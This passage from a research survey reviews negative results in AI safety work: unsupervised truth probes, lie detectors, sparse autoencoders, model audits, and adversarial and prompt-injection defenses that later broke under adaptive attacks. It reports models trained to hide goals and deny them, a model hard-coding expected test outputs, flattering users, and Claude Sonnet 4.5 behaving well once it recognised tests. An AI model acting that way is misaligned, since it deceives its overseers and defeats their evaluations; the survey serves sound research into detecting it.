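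ICM's success offers little support for the idea behind CCS. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions, results on common misconceptions got only moderately worse. The check mattered a great deal for choosing between replies, but mainly because it stopped the search from giving everything the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of ICM's success to mutual predictability, which depends on what the model has already learned about which labels belong together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work, in which ICM and several related methods favor the set of answers that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. That rule works well to the extent that the correct answers are also the ones with the shortest descriptions.

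Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and labelled that one as better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. This limit is fairly harmless, since nobody could guess such an arbitrary preference. It would be worse if the labels perfectly fitted a concept that was clear to the model but wasn't the one people wanted, such as what most people believe.

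Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) raised this concern in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* after testing simpler alternatives to ICM. They saw no strong reason to expect such techniques to extract superhuman knowledge, because the techniques might fail wherever a prominent, consistent human belief is wrong.

### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published tests of that concern in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They argued that earlier datasets were too convenient because truth was the most prominent feature, about half of the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They removed each convenience in turn and tested unsupervised methods alongside "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labels on an easy task in the hope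 that they will work on a harder one.

One experiment tested the probes with a distraction meant to be more prominent than truth. A Llama model received one correct and one incorrect solution to a math problem, along with a sentence attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually reduced it by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractions reduce accuracy more.

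The distraction can also occur naturally. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could tell which statements from a fact-checking website were correct. Nearly every method's answers agreed more closely with whether a statement was left-wing than with whether it was true. The only exceptions were some of the combined methods they had designed themselves.

Unbalanced data cause trouble for a different reason. If every solution in the training set is correct, then every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. CCS and PCA got significantly worse in this case. But they did as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect, although the same reasoning applies, and Canavan and colleagues had no explanation.

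They also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. No method trained on these data scored above 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

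For the unanswerable questions, they mixed math problems with political claims about how things ought to be, which have no correct label. A good method should give extreme scores to the math and middling scores to the politics. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the math problems:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the math scores ÷ variance of all the scores

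If the math scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 1, and both have the same average, the math scores account for 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80% of the total variance. If the two sets of scores look identical, the figure is 50%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some were good at the math, so their scores were about as confident on gun rights as on arithmetic. This is the least realistic of the tests, because the two kinds of question look so different that some methods learned to tell them apart.

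Canavan and colleagues tried combining up to 256 different probes, in case at least some of them had isolated truth, and mixing unsupervised training with labels from an easy task. Both helped in some cases, but no technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed grouping similar contrast pairs and normalizing each group separately, so that a distraction shared by the group would cancel out. With the professor in the prompt, this was not appreciably better than ordinary normalization.

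The professor closely resembles Alice, and this time the trick worked on methods that Farquhar and colleagues had never tested. Their negative result therefore predicted later failures unusually well. The case against ICM is less direct, because Canavan and colleagues didn't run it. They used a method that takes less compute and gives similar accuracy on standard tasks, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also didn't test any method that retrains the model, as ICM usually does. ICM probably has the same weakness, since it also depends on what comes naturally to the model, but this still needs to be tested.

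People want unsupervised methods for questions where they have no correct answers to check the results against, such as whether an AI is breaking the law in a way nobody can see. Canavan and colleagues warn that in such cases a bad method could go undetected until it fails catastrophically.

### What is left of the idea

Consistency alone does not pick out truth. The theorems prove this for the CCS loss, and Levinstein and Herrmann's argument extends it to the other laws of probability. In the experiments, the methods often found whichever feature was most prominent. That feature is sometimes truth, which is why CCS and ICM can score well, but neither method guarantees that it will be.

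Despite these results, models may still represent truth, and a probe with some supervision may be able to read it. Results from labeled probes support this possibility. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, on sorting texts by topic, a labeled probe solved the task while every unsupervised method performed close to chance, so the activations contained information that the unsupervised methods missed.

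Labels rule out only the features that disagree with them. A few labeled reviews can eliminate the "Banana" feature. But labels can't separate truth from what people believe on questions that everybody gets wrong, which is also the problem with the human simulator in ELK.

Recent tests suggest that supervised probes have trouble well before that point. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. They tried eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

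*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold one belief and state the opposite, and on these, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the models' written reasoning stayed strong, with 82% accuracy. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Cooney had used the same written reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

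## What do the negative results on sparse autoencoders establish?

The unsupervised probes were meant to find truth in a model's activations, but often picked up something more prominent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns without labels, but its designers want it to list everything the activations represent, so that people can pick out what they need. Somebody worried about deception could look up the entries about deceiving people, and might notice others that nobody had thought to look for. Interpretability researchers have worked heavily on SAEs since 2023, but in several studies since early 2025, SAEs have done worse than much simpler methods.

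### More concepts than dimensions

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single entry of the activations, called a neuron, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation vector x is a weighted sum of these directions:

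x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

The number of features m can be far larger than the number of entries in x, as long as nearly all the weights are zero for any given piece of text.

Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, whose directions point at 0°, 120° and 240° around a circle. If x has length 1 and points at 60°, it could be f₁ + f₂. It could also be 2f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃, because the three directions cancel out and adding one of each changes nothing. If features are rarely active, f₁ + f₂ is the better guess because it needs two features instead of three.

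An SAE makes this kind of guess automatically. Its encoder turns x into a long list of numbers called latents, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimizes this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favors explanations that use few latents. Both explanations in the example reconstruct x perfectly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2 for f₁ + f₂ and 0.5 for the longer one. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead cap the number of latents that can be active at once.

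To find out what a latent means, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model read them and write a label. In one striking case, Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer. But nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, so for a while researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few latents. It wasn't clear whether an SAE with a good reconstruction score would be good for anything else.

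### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task, detecting requests from users who want help doing harm. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to hold up better out of distribution than an ordinary linear probe. An ordinary probe is dense, meaning that it can use every entry of the activations, so it can pick up incidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it trains on. A probe limited to a few latents should be less prone to this.

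The researchers used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and included kinds of disguised requests that the probes had not seen. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

The dense probe scored 1.0 in training and above 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but out of distribution they did clearly worse than the dense probe, contrary to the prediction. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

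The SAE lost information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a dense probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, where the team had hoped SAEs would help.

SAEs did help clean up the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to detect question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such differences helped the dense probe too, so the final scores leave out some of what the SAE contributed.

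The reason the SAE probes did worse is less clear. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done poorly. Smith and colleagues said that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether an ideal SAE should outperform a dense probe on this task. Their experiment is good evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests, but much weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to anything real.

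The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It said its own results alone would not have justified this, and that "no individual negative result is a strong update", since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. It was more worried by the overall record. Other groups had found SAEs worse than simple methods at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge from them, and most of the clear successes were on rather niche tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. It still expected them to be useful for investigating puzzling behavior.

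### A hundred more tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) made it much less likely that Google DeepMind's negative result was just due to an unsuitable task. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, but this one covered 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognizing basketball players' names to guessing which headlines had run on a front page. The researchers also made the tasks harder in ways that should favor SAEs, by using very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or out-of-distribution data.

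The researchers compared two ways of choosing a probe for each task. The first tries five standard methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The second does the same with SAE probes as an extra option. If SAEs add anything, the second should do better on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance went down slightly. The conclusion was the same when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores can mislead when labels are wrong or data is out-of-distribution, so for those cases the researchers compared SAE probes directly with ordinary linear ones. The SAE probes did worse in both.

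One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, where guessing would score 0.5. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label described the English examples accurately, but anyone relying on it would have expected the latent to work in French too.

Several promising results disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baseline. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using latents from the whole text rather than just the last word. When the researchers tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probe still used only the last word. When it also used the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

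Something similar happened when the researchers used SAEs to look for errors in the data. They used a latent that responded to ungrammatical text to discover that a well-known grammar dataset labeled many ungrammatical sentences as correct. They then found that an ordinary probe could reveal this too, although the single latent was considerably better than the probe at classifying the mislabeled sentences.

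These two studies make a strong case for starting with an ordinary probe if you already have a concept in mind and some labeled examples. They can't show whether the latents are the model's real features, because a correct list of features could still be an inconvenient way to detect harmful intent.

### Testing SAEs on known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed that question using features they had made up. They generated vectors with 100 entries by combining 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active in each vector. They tested four SAE architectures, setting the number of features and the number active at once to match the data.

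In the simpler setting, every feature was equally common. Three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as fairly good reconstruction, but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. In the harder and more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but the same three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

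The two-neuron example shows how an SAE can reconstruct data well from the wrong features. Suppose an SAE is allowed to use two latents at a time and learns directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each true feature is then the sum of two learned directions, and the SAE can reconstruct every possible x perfectly even though all three of its directions are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping parts of them random. In some, they fixed the encoder or the decoder's directions at their random starting values. In others, they let the decoder's directions move, but only within about 37° of where they started. The best of these partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

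| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (how well a label predicts when its latent is active) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result undermines the use of a high interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found real features. But the word "random" makes it sound worse than it is. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so letting a direction turn by 37° leaves plenty of room for learning. SAEs with fixed directions did clearly worse on most measures, explaining only about 58% of the variance, for example. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs,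 not a verdict on SAEs in general.

Later work suggests that part of the problem can be fixed. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested SAEs in 16 synthetic settings and found that they recover features well when there are relatively few and all are about equally common, but much worse otherwise. The best architecture also depends on the setting. With about 9,000 equally common features, the directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for a standard SAE (1 is a perfect match). Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder, which estimates all the latents in one step, with a procedure that searches for the best latents for each input. This recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

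So the failures on synthetic data don't rule out the broader idea of finding features through sparsity. However, these data were built to fit the superposition hypothesis. On real models, Choi and colleagues could show only that their method gives more consistent results across training runs, which doesn't establish that the results are correct.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

If researchers can't check SAEs against true features, they need good indirect tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked how scores changed during training, and checked whether scores on synthetic data rose with the share of true features an SAE recovered.

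Two of the tests, which remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes, failed badly. At some settings their scores fell as training continued, as if training made the SAEs worse. On one of them, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. The most reliable was the probing test based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even it did poorly at separating SAEs with similar designs.

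This casts doubt on many claims that one SAE design is slightly better than another. It also weakens one of the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement across eight architectures released over about two years, but noise could have hidden small improvements. Their main finding, that ordinary probes beat SAE probes, is less affected because it doesn't depend on ranking SAEs against each other.

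Chanin's figures also suggest that the trained SAEs' lead of 0.03 over partly random SAEs on the interpretability test is probably real, since two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The lead is still small for the amount of training involved.

### Known and unknown concepts

Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but think they apply only to tasks that start from a concept somebody has already chosen, such as detecting harmful intent, steering a model toward a topic or making it forget a subject. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), they argue that SAEs are much better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified.

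For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on headlines. An SAE trained on headlines provides candidate concepts, and the researcher labels the ones that predict clicks. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods. In another, researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed this.

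It makes sense that SAEs do better at suggesting concepts than at detecting them. A latent that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept to someone who then checks it directly against the data.

The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing most of them, so new results would test it better. It also gives only limited support for using SAEs in alignment research, where researchers often know what they are looking for, such as deception. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see no reason for more SAE research.

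### Evidence from model audits

Audits are a natural test of SAEs because an auditor looks for hidden or unintended behavior in a model without knowing what it is. In a 2025 exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs, but notes that the teams in this exercise had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the solutions were therefore close to a sophisticated text search, which might not work in a real audit.

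In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent was right 35.5% of the time. SAEs gave it little benefit on any type of model. The most helpful tool raised its success rate to 58.0%. This tool had another model write varied text openings for the model under investigation to continue, and it needed no access to activations.

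SAEs clearly helped in at least one case, where a model was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed it latents about AI governance and criticism of government. But three other tools raised this to 14 or 15.

The agent caused some of the failures. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test outputs. The SAE surfaced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

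These results support only part of the reply from Peng and colleagues. SAEs can suggest concepts an investigator had not thought of, but AuditBench, the broadest comparison of this kind so far, gives no sign that they do this better than simpler tools.

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behavior and mentions their use in the safety report on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It also calls the process "unwieldy", because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active latents, many of them about things like syntax. To address this, Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before applying an SAE.

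Anthropic has also developed an alternative to SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They say that SAEs can have unpredictable gaps in coverage and that someone still has to interpret each latent. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the new method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

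The descriptions also contain invented details, so auditors have to confirm what they find in other ways. The method keeps an important part of the original idea, learning without labels by reconstructing activations, but it replaces the list of directions with ordinary sentences.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on full reverse-engineering. In its account of why, the team says it made significant tactical errors during 2024, when it spent much of its time improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations. It could not tell from a smaller reconstruction error what SAEs could do, and it thinks it would have learned much faster by testing them on practical tasks. The team now recommends that researchers start with a goal that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and keep asking whether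 success on the task would really mean progress toward the goal.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nanda cited in his talk. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier the team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. The team did not abandon SAEs altogether, and later in December it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the collection of SAEs used in the March study.

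One objection is that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and nobody can predict which ones will be useful. The team says this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But it still thinks too many researchers choose such projects because they enjoy them, and it suggests stopping after about two weeks to check for signs of progress. The team agrees that it is giving up in a strict technical sense, but only on complete reverse-engineering, which it no longer thinks is necessary.

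A commenter on the post doubted that researchers should have to explain in advance how their work will pay off, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world. This is a fair point about choosing research topics, but it doesn't excuse how researchers evaluated SAEs. A team can start a project out of curiosity and still compare the result with a simple baseline, which would have revealed the weakness of SAE probes sooner. The objection is stronger against applying a two-week check to a project like ARC's, which may take years to produce anything a practical task could measure.

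## Why did defenses that passed their own tests break later?

Sparse autoencoders looked better than they were partly because researchers scored them on the wrong thing. Researchers who built defenses for image classifiers had a related problem. They were right to test whether an attacker could fool the classifier, but they often used attacks too weak to settle the question.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An altered photo of a cat may look unchanged to a person while the classifier labels it "truck". Researchers limit the size of the alteration, often by allowing the attacker to change each color value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A defense is a change to the model, its training or its inputs that is meant to keep the model's answers correct on altered images, or at least to detect those images so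 that the system can reject them.

Some of this work is about real attackers, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that it can also be used to look for failures too rare to turn up in random tests.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under the worst change within the limit. Nobody can try every change, so researchers search for a harmful one and count the image as safe if the search fails. A search that misses harmful changes therefore makes the defense look stronger than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 unaltered images right, but some permitted change would fool it on 90 of those. Its robust accuracy is 5%, but if the search finds harmful changes for only 20 of those 90 images, the researchers will report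 75%.

The usual search for adversarial examples follows the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defense can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, much as safety training can hide a behavior without removing it. A search designed for ordinary classifiers then fails, so the measured accuracy under attack goes up. To find out whether the adversarial examples are gone, testers have to study the defense and design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack.

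Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, except for a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues want researchers to make the same assumption about defenses, because a design is unlikely to stay secret.

### Three rounds of retesting

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten methods for detecting altered images. Some used a second network as a detector. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or activations, or checked whether blurring the image or adding randomness to the network changed the answer. Carlini and Wagner first tried a strong standard attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten methods did much worse against it than their designers believed. One detector caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of the stronger ones, and it rejected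 28% of ordinary images.

Adaptive attacks beat all ten defenses. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The best defense randomly switched off parts of the network. On small color photos, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

Some weaknesses went unnoticed because the defenses were tested on easy data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found a statistical difference between ordinary and altered images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the blank border around each digit, where the alterations left faint marks. They found no detectable difference on color photos.

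A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers all claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, and strong gradient-based attacks had become a standard test. But seven of the nine defenses did well because their gradients were useless to attackers, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The designers of one defense had dismissed a more thorough test as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues retested that defense, its accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

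By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and found that all thirteen were weaker than reported. They chose the defenses for a variety of ideas rather than at random, but they published the results for every defense they chose.

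This time the designers had usually made mistakes in carrying out their adaptive attacks. Some reused an attack built by someone else for an earlier defense. Others stopped searching for an attack too soon, or had the search maximize a score that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues built stronger attacks using existing techniques, and concluded that the designers' methods were the problem.

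The table compares the accuracy designers reported on altered images with the accuracy measured in retests. The datasets and limits vary, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Year of retest | What the defense does | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Encodes pixel values in coarse steps, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Cleans up the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
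| 2020 | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
| 2020 | Combines several deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% |
| 2020 | Mixes the image with other images before classifying it | 57% | 44% |
| 2020 | Adds a separate detector for each class | 30% | 11% |

Some of these defenses also failed to improve much on a simple baseline. The network that mixed images scored 42.5% without the mixing, so the mixing added almost nothing. Adversarial training, which I describe below, scored about 50% by itself in the 2018 tests, so adding the pixel encoding lowered its score by about 20 points.

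Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues retested replied and confirmed that the new results were accurate. The ideas behind the defenses may still have value. One team trained its network on images with many pixels randomly deleted and then filled in. The full defense's accuracy under attack fell from 35% to 15%, but Tramèr and colleagues could not push the network inside it below 10%, which they found remarkable for a network without adversarial training.

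### Checklists and automated tests

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for designers based on the failures up to 2019. They recommended that designers state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and assume that the attacker understands the defense. They also recommended reporting accuracy on unaltered images and releasing code. The designers of seven of the ten methods in the 2017 study had not released theirs.

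Several items on the checklist test whether the attack works. For example, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the permitted changes are very large. One of the defenses from 2020 had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% even when the attacker could move every color value by half of its full range. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same plain gray, and no classifier can sort identical images into ten classes with 40% accuracy. The attack must have been failing for a reason other than the defense's robustness, yet the designers had presented the graph of these results as evidence of robustness.

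The checklist comes with a warning that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item. It is also easy to fill in without much thought. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item, but its entry on the attacker's goals and abilities mostly names things the defense doesn't contain, such as a detector.

Automated attacks make results easier to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that covers more than 120 models. However, AutoAttack only partly broke two of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They argue that no fixed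 test can be enough, because for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test the attacks used to evaluate defenses. Researchers modify the defended model so that it has adversarial examples they know about, then check whether their attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure to find others is little evidence that the defense works. This check could have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

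### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 survived retesting, and both used adversarial training. The better-known version, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights to minimize this quantity:

average over training images x of [maximum over permitted changes δ of the error on x + δ]

For each training image, the computer searches for the change that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this method on altered small color photos and could not invalidate its designers' claims. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports 75.28% for the most robust model on the leaderboard, using the same photos and nearly the same limit on changes.

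That model gets 93.6% of unaltered photos right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Adversarial training also gives only limited protection against kinds of changes that weren't in the training. The 75.28% still depends on attacks having failed, so a better attack could lower it.

### Certified robustness

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within some limit can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get such a proof by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying every copy and returning the most common answer. Let σ be the size of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

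R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value, where color values run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat" and 10% as "dog", then R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.64. An attacker could change one color value by about 160 out of 255, or a thousand of them by about 5 each, and the answer would still be "cat".

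The proof works because altering the image only shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. A shift of size d can't reduce the share of "cat" answers below Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. This lower bound is 74% at d = 0.32 and stays above half until d reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds even when gradients are useless.

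The system has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. It also guarantees only that the answer won't change, not that it's right. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand categories, one smoothed classifier got 67% of unaltered photos right, and for 49% the answer was both right and certified up to a radius of 0.5. For another classifier, 44% were right, and 12% were both right and certified up to a radius of 3. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best uncertified defenses often had far better estimated robustness. But better attacks kept showing that estimates like these were too high, while a correct proof still holds when somebody invents a better attack.

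### The same mistake with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested 12 defenses for language models and concluded that current evaluations of their robustness give misleading results.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims and traces the method to Tramèr and colleagues. But most tests still use a fixed list of known attacks, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). That study ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups, adapting the attacks to the defender's responses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter outside the model, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, though these all came from one automated attacker.

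*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a better way to report tests of safeguards that check an AI agent's actions from outside the model. Under its protocol, the attacker knows the safeguard's rules, and testers report how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent does compared with an unprotected one, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down. The paper treats success and failure as equally worth knowing, and concludes that "the field is repeating its mistake" if these safeguards fall as earlier ones did.

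### How much did researchers learn?

The retests changed how designers tested their defenses, and the lesson carried over from images to language models. In 2017 most designers had not tested against an informed attacker at all. By 2020 nearly all had tried to, and although they did it badly, their mistakes were subtler. Tramèr and colleagues called this a marked improvement.

Designers probably keep making this error because the knowledge is hard to apply. They can look up which old defenses failed, but they have to work out from scratch how a new one might fail, usually after spending months trying to make it succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to then change their frame of mind and try as hard as they can to show that their own defense doesn't work.

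Some of the researchers who did the retesting are much gloomier about the defenses themselves. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr say that even defending against small changes to images remains a largely unsolved "toy" problem after a decade of work. They expect language models to be harder to defend because an attacker can type anything and "harmful" has no exact definition. People also still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so designers can't rely on a program to find the worst case. They warn that another decade of research may produce no meaningful progress. The rise from 47% to 75% on small photos suggests their view is a little too harsh for images, but researchers could measure that rise only because they had agreed on exactly what the attacker was allowed to do.

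## Which negative results exposed false assurance?

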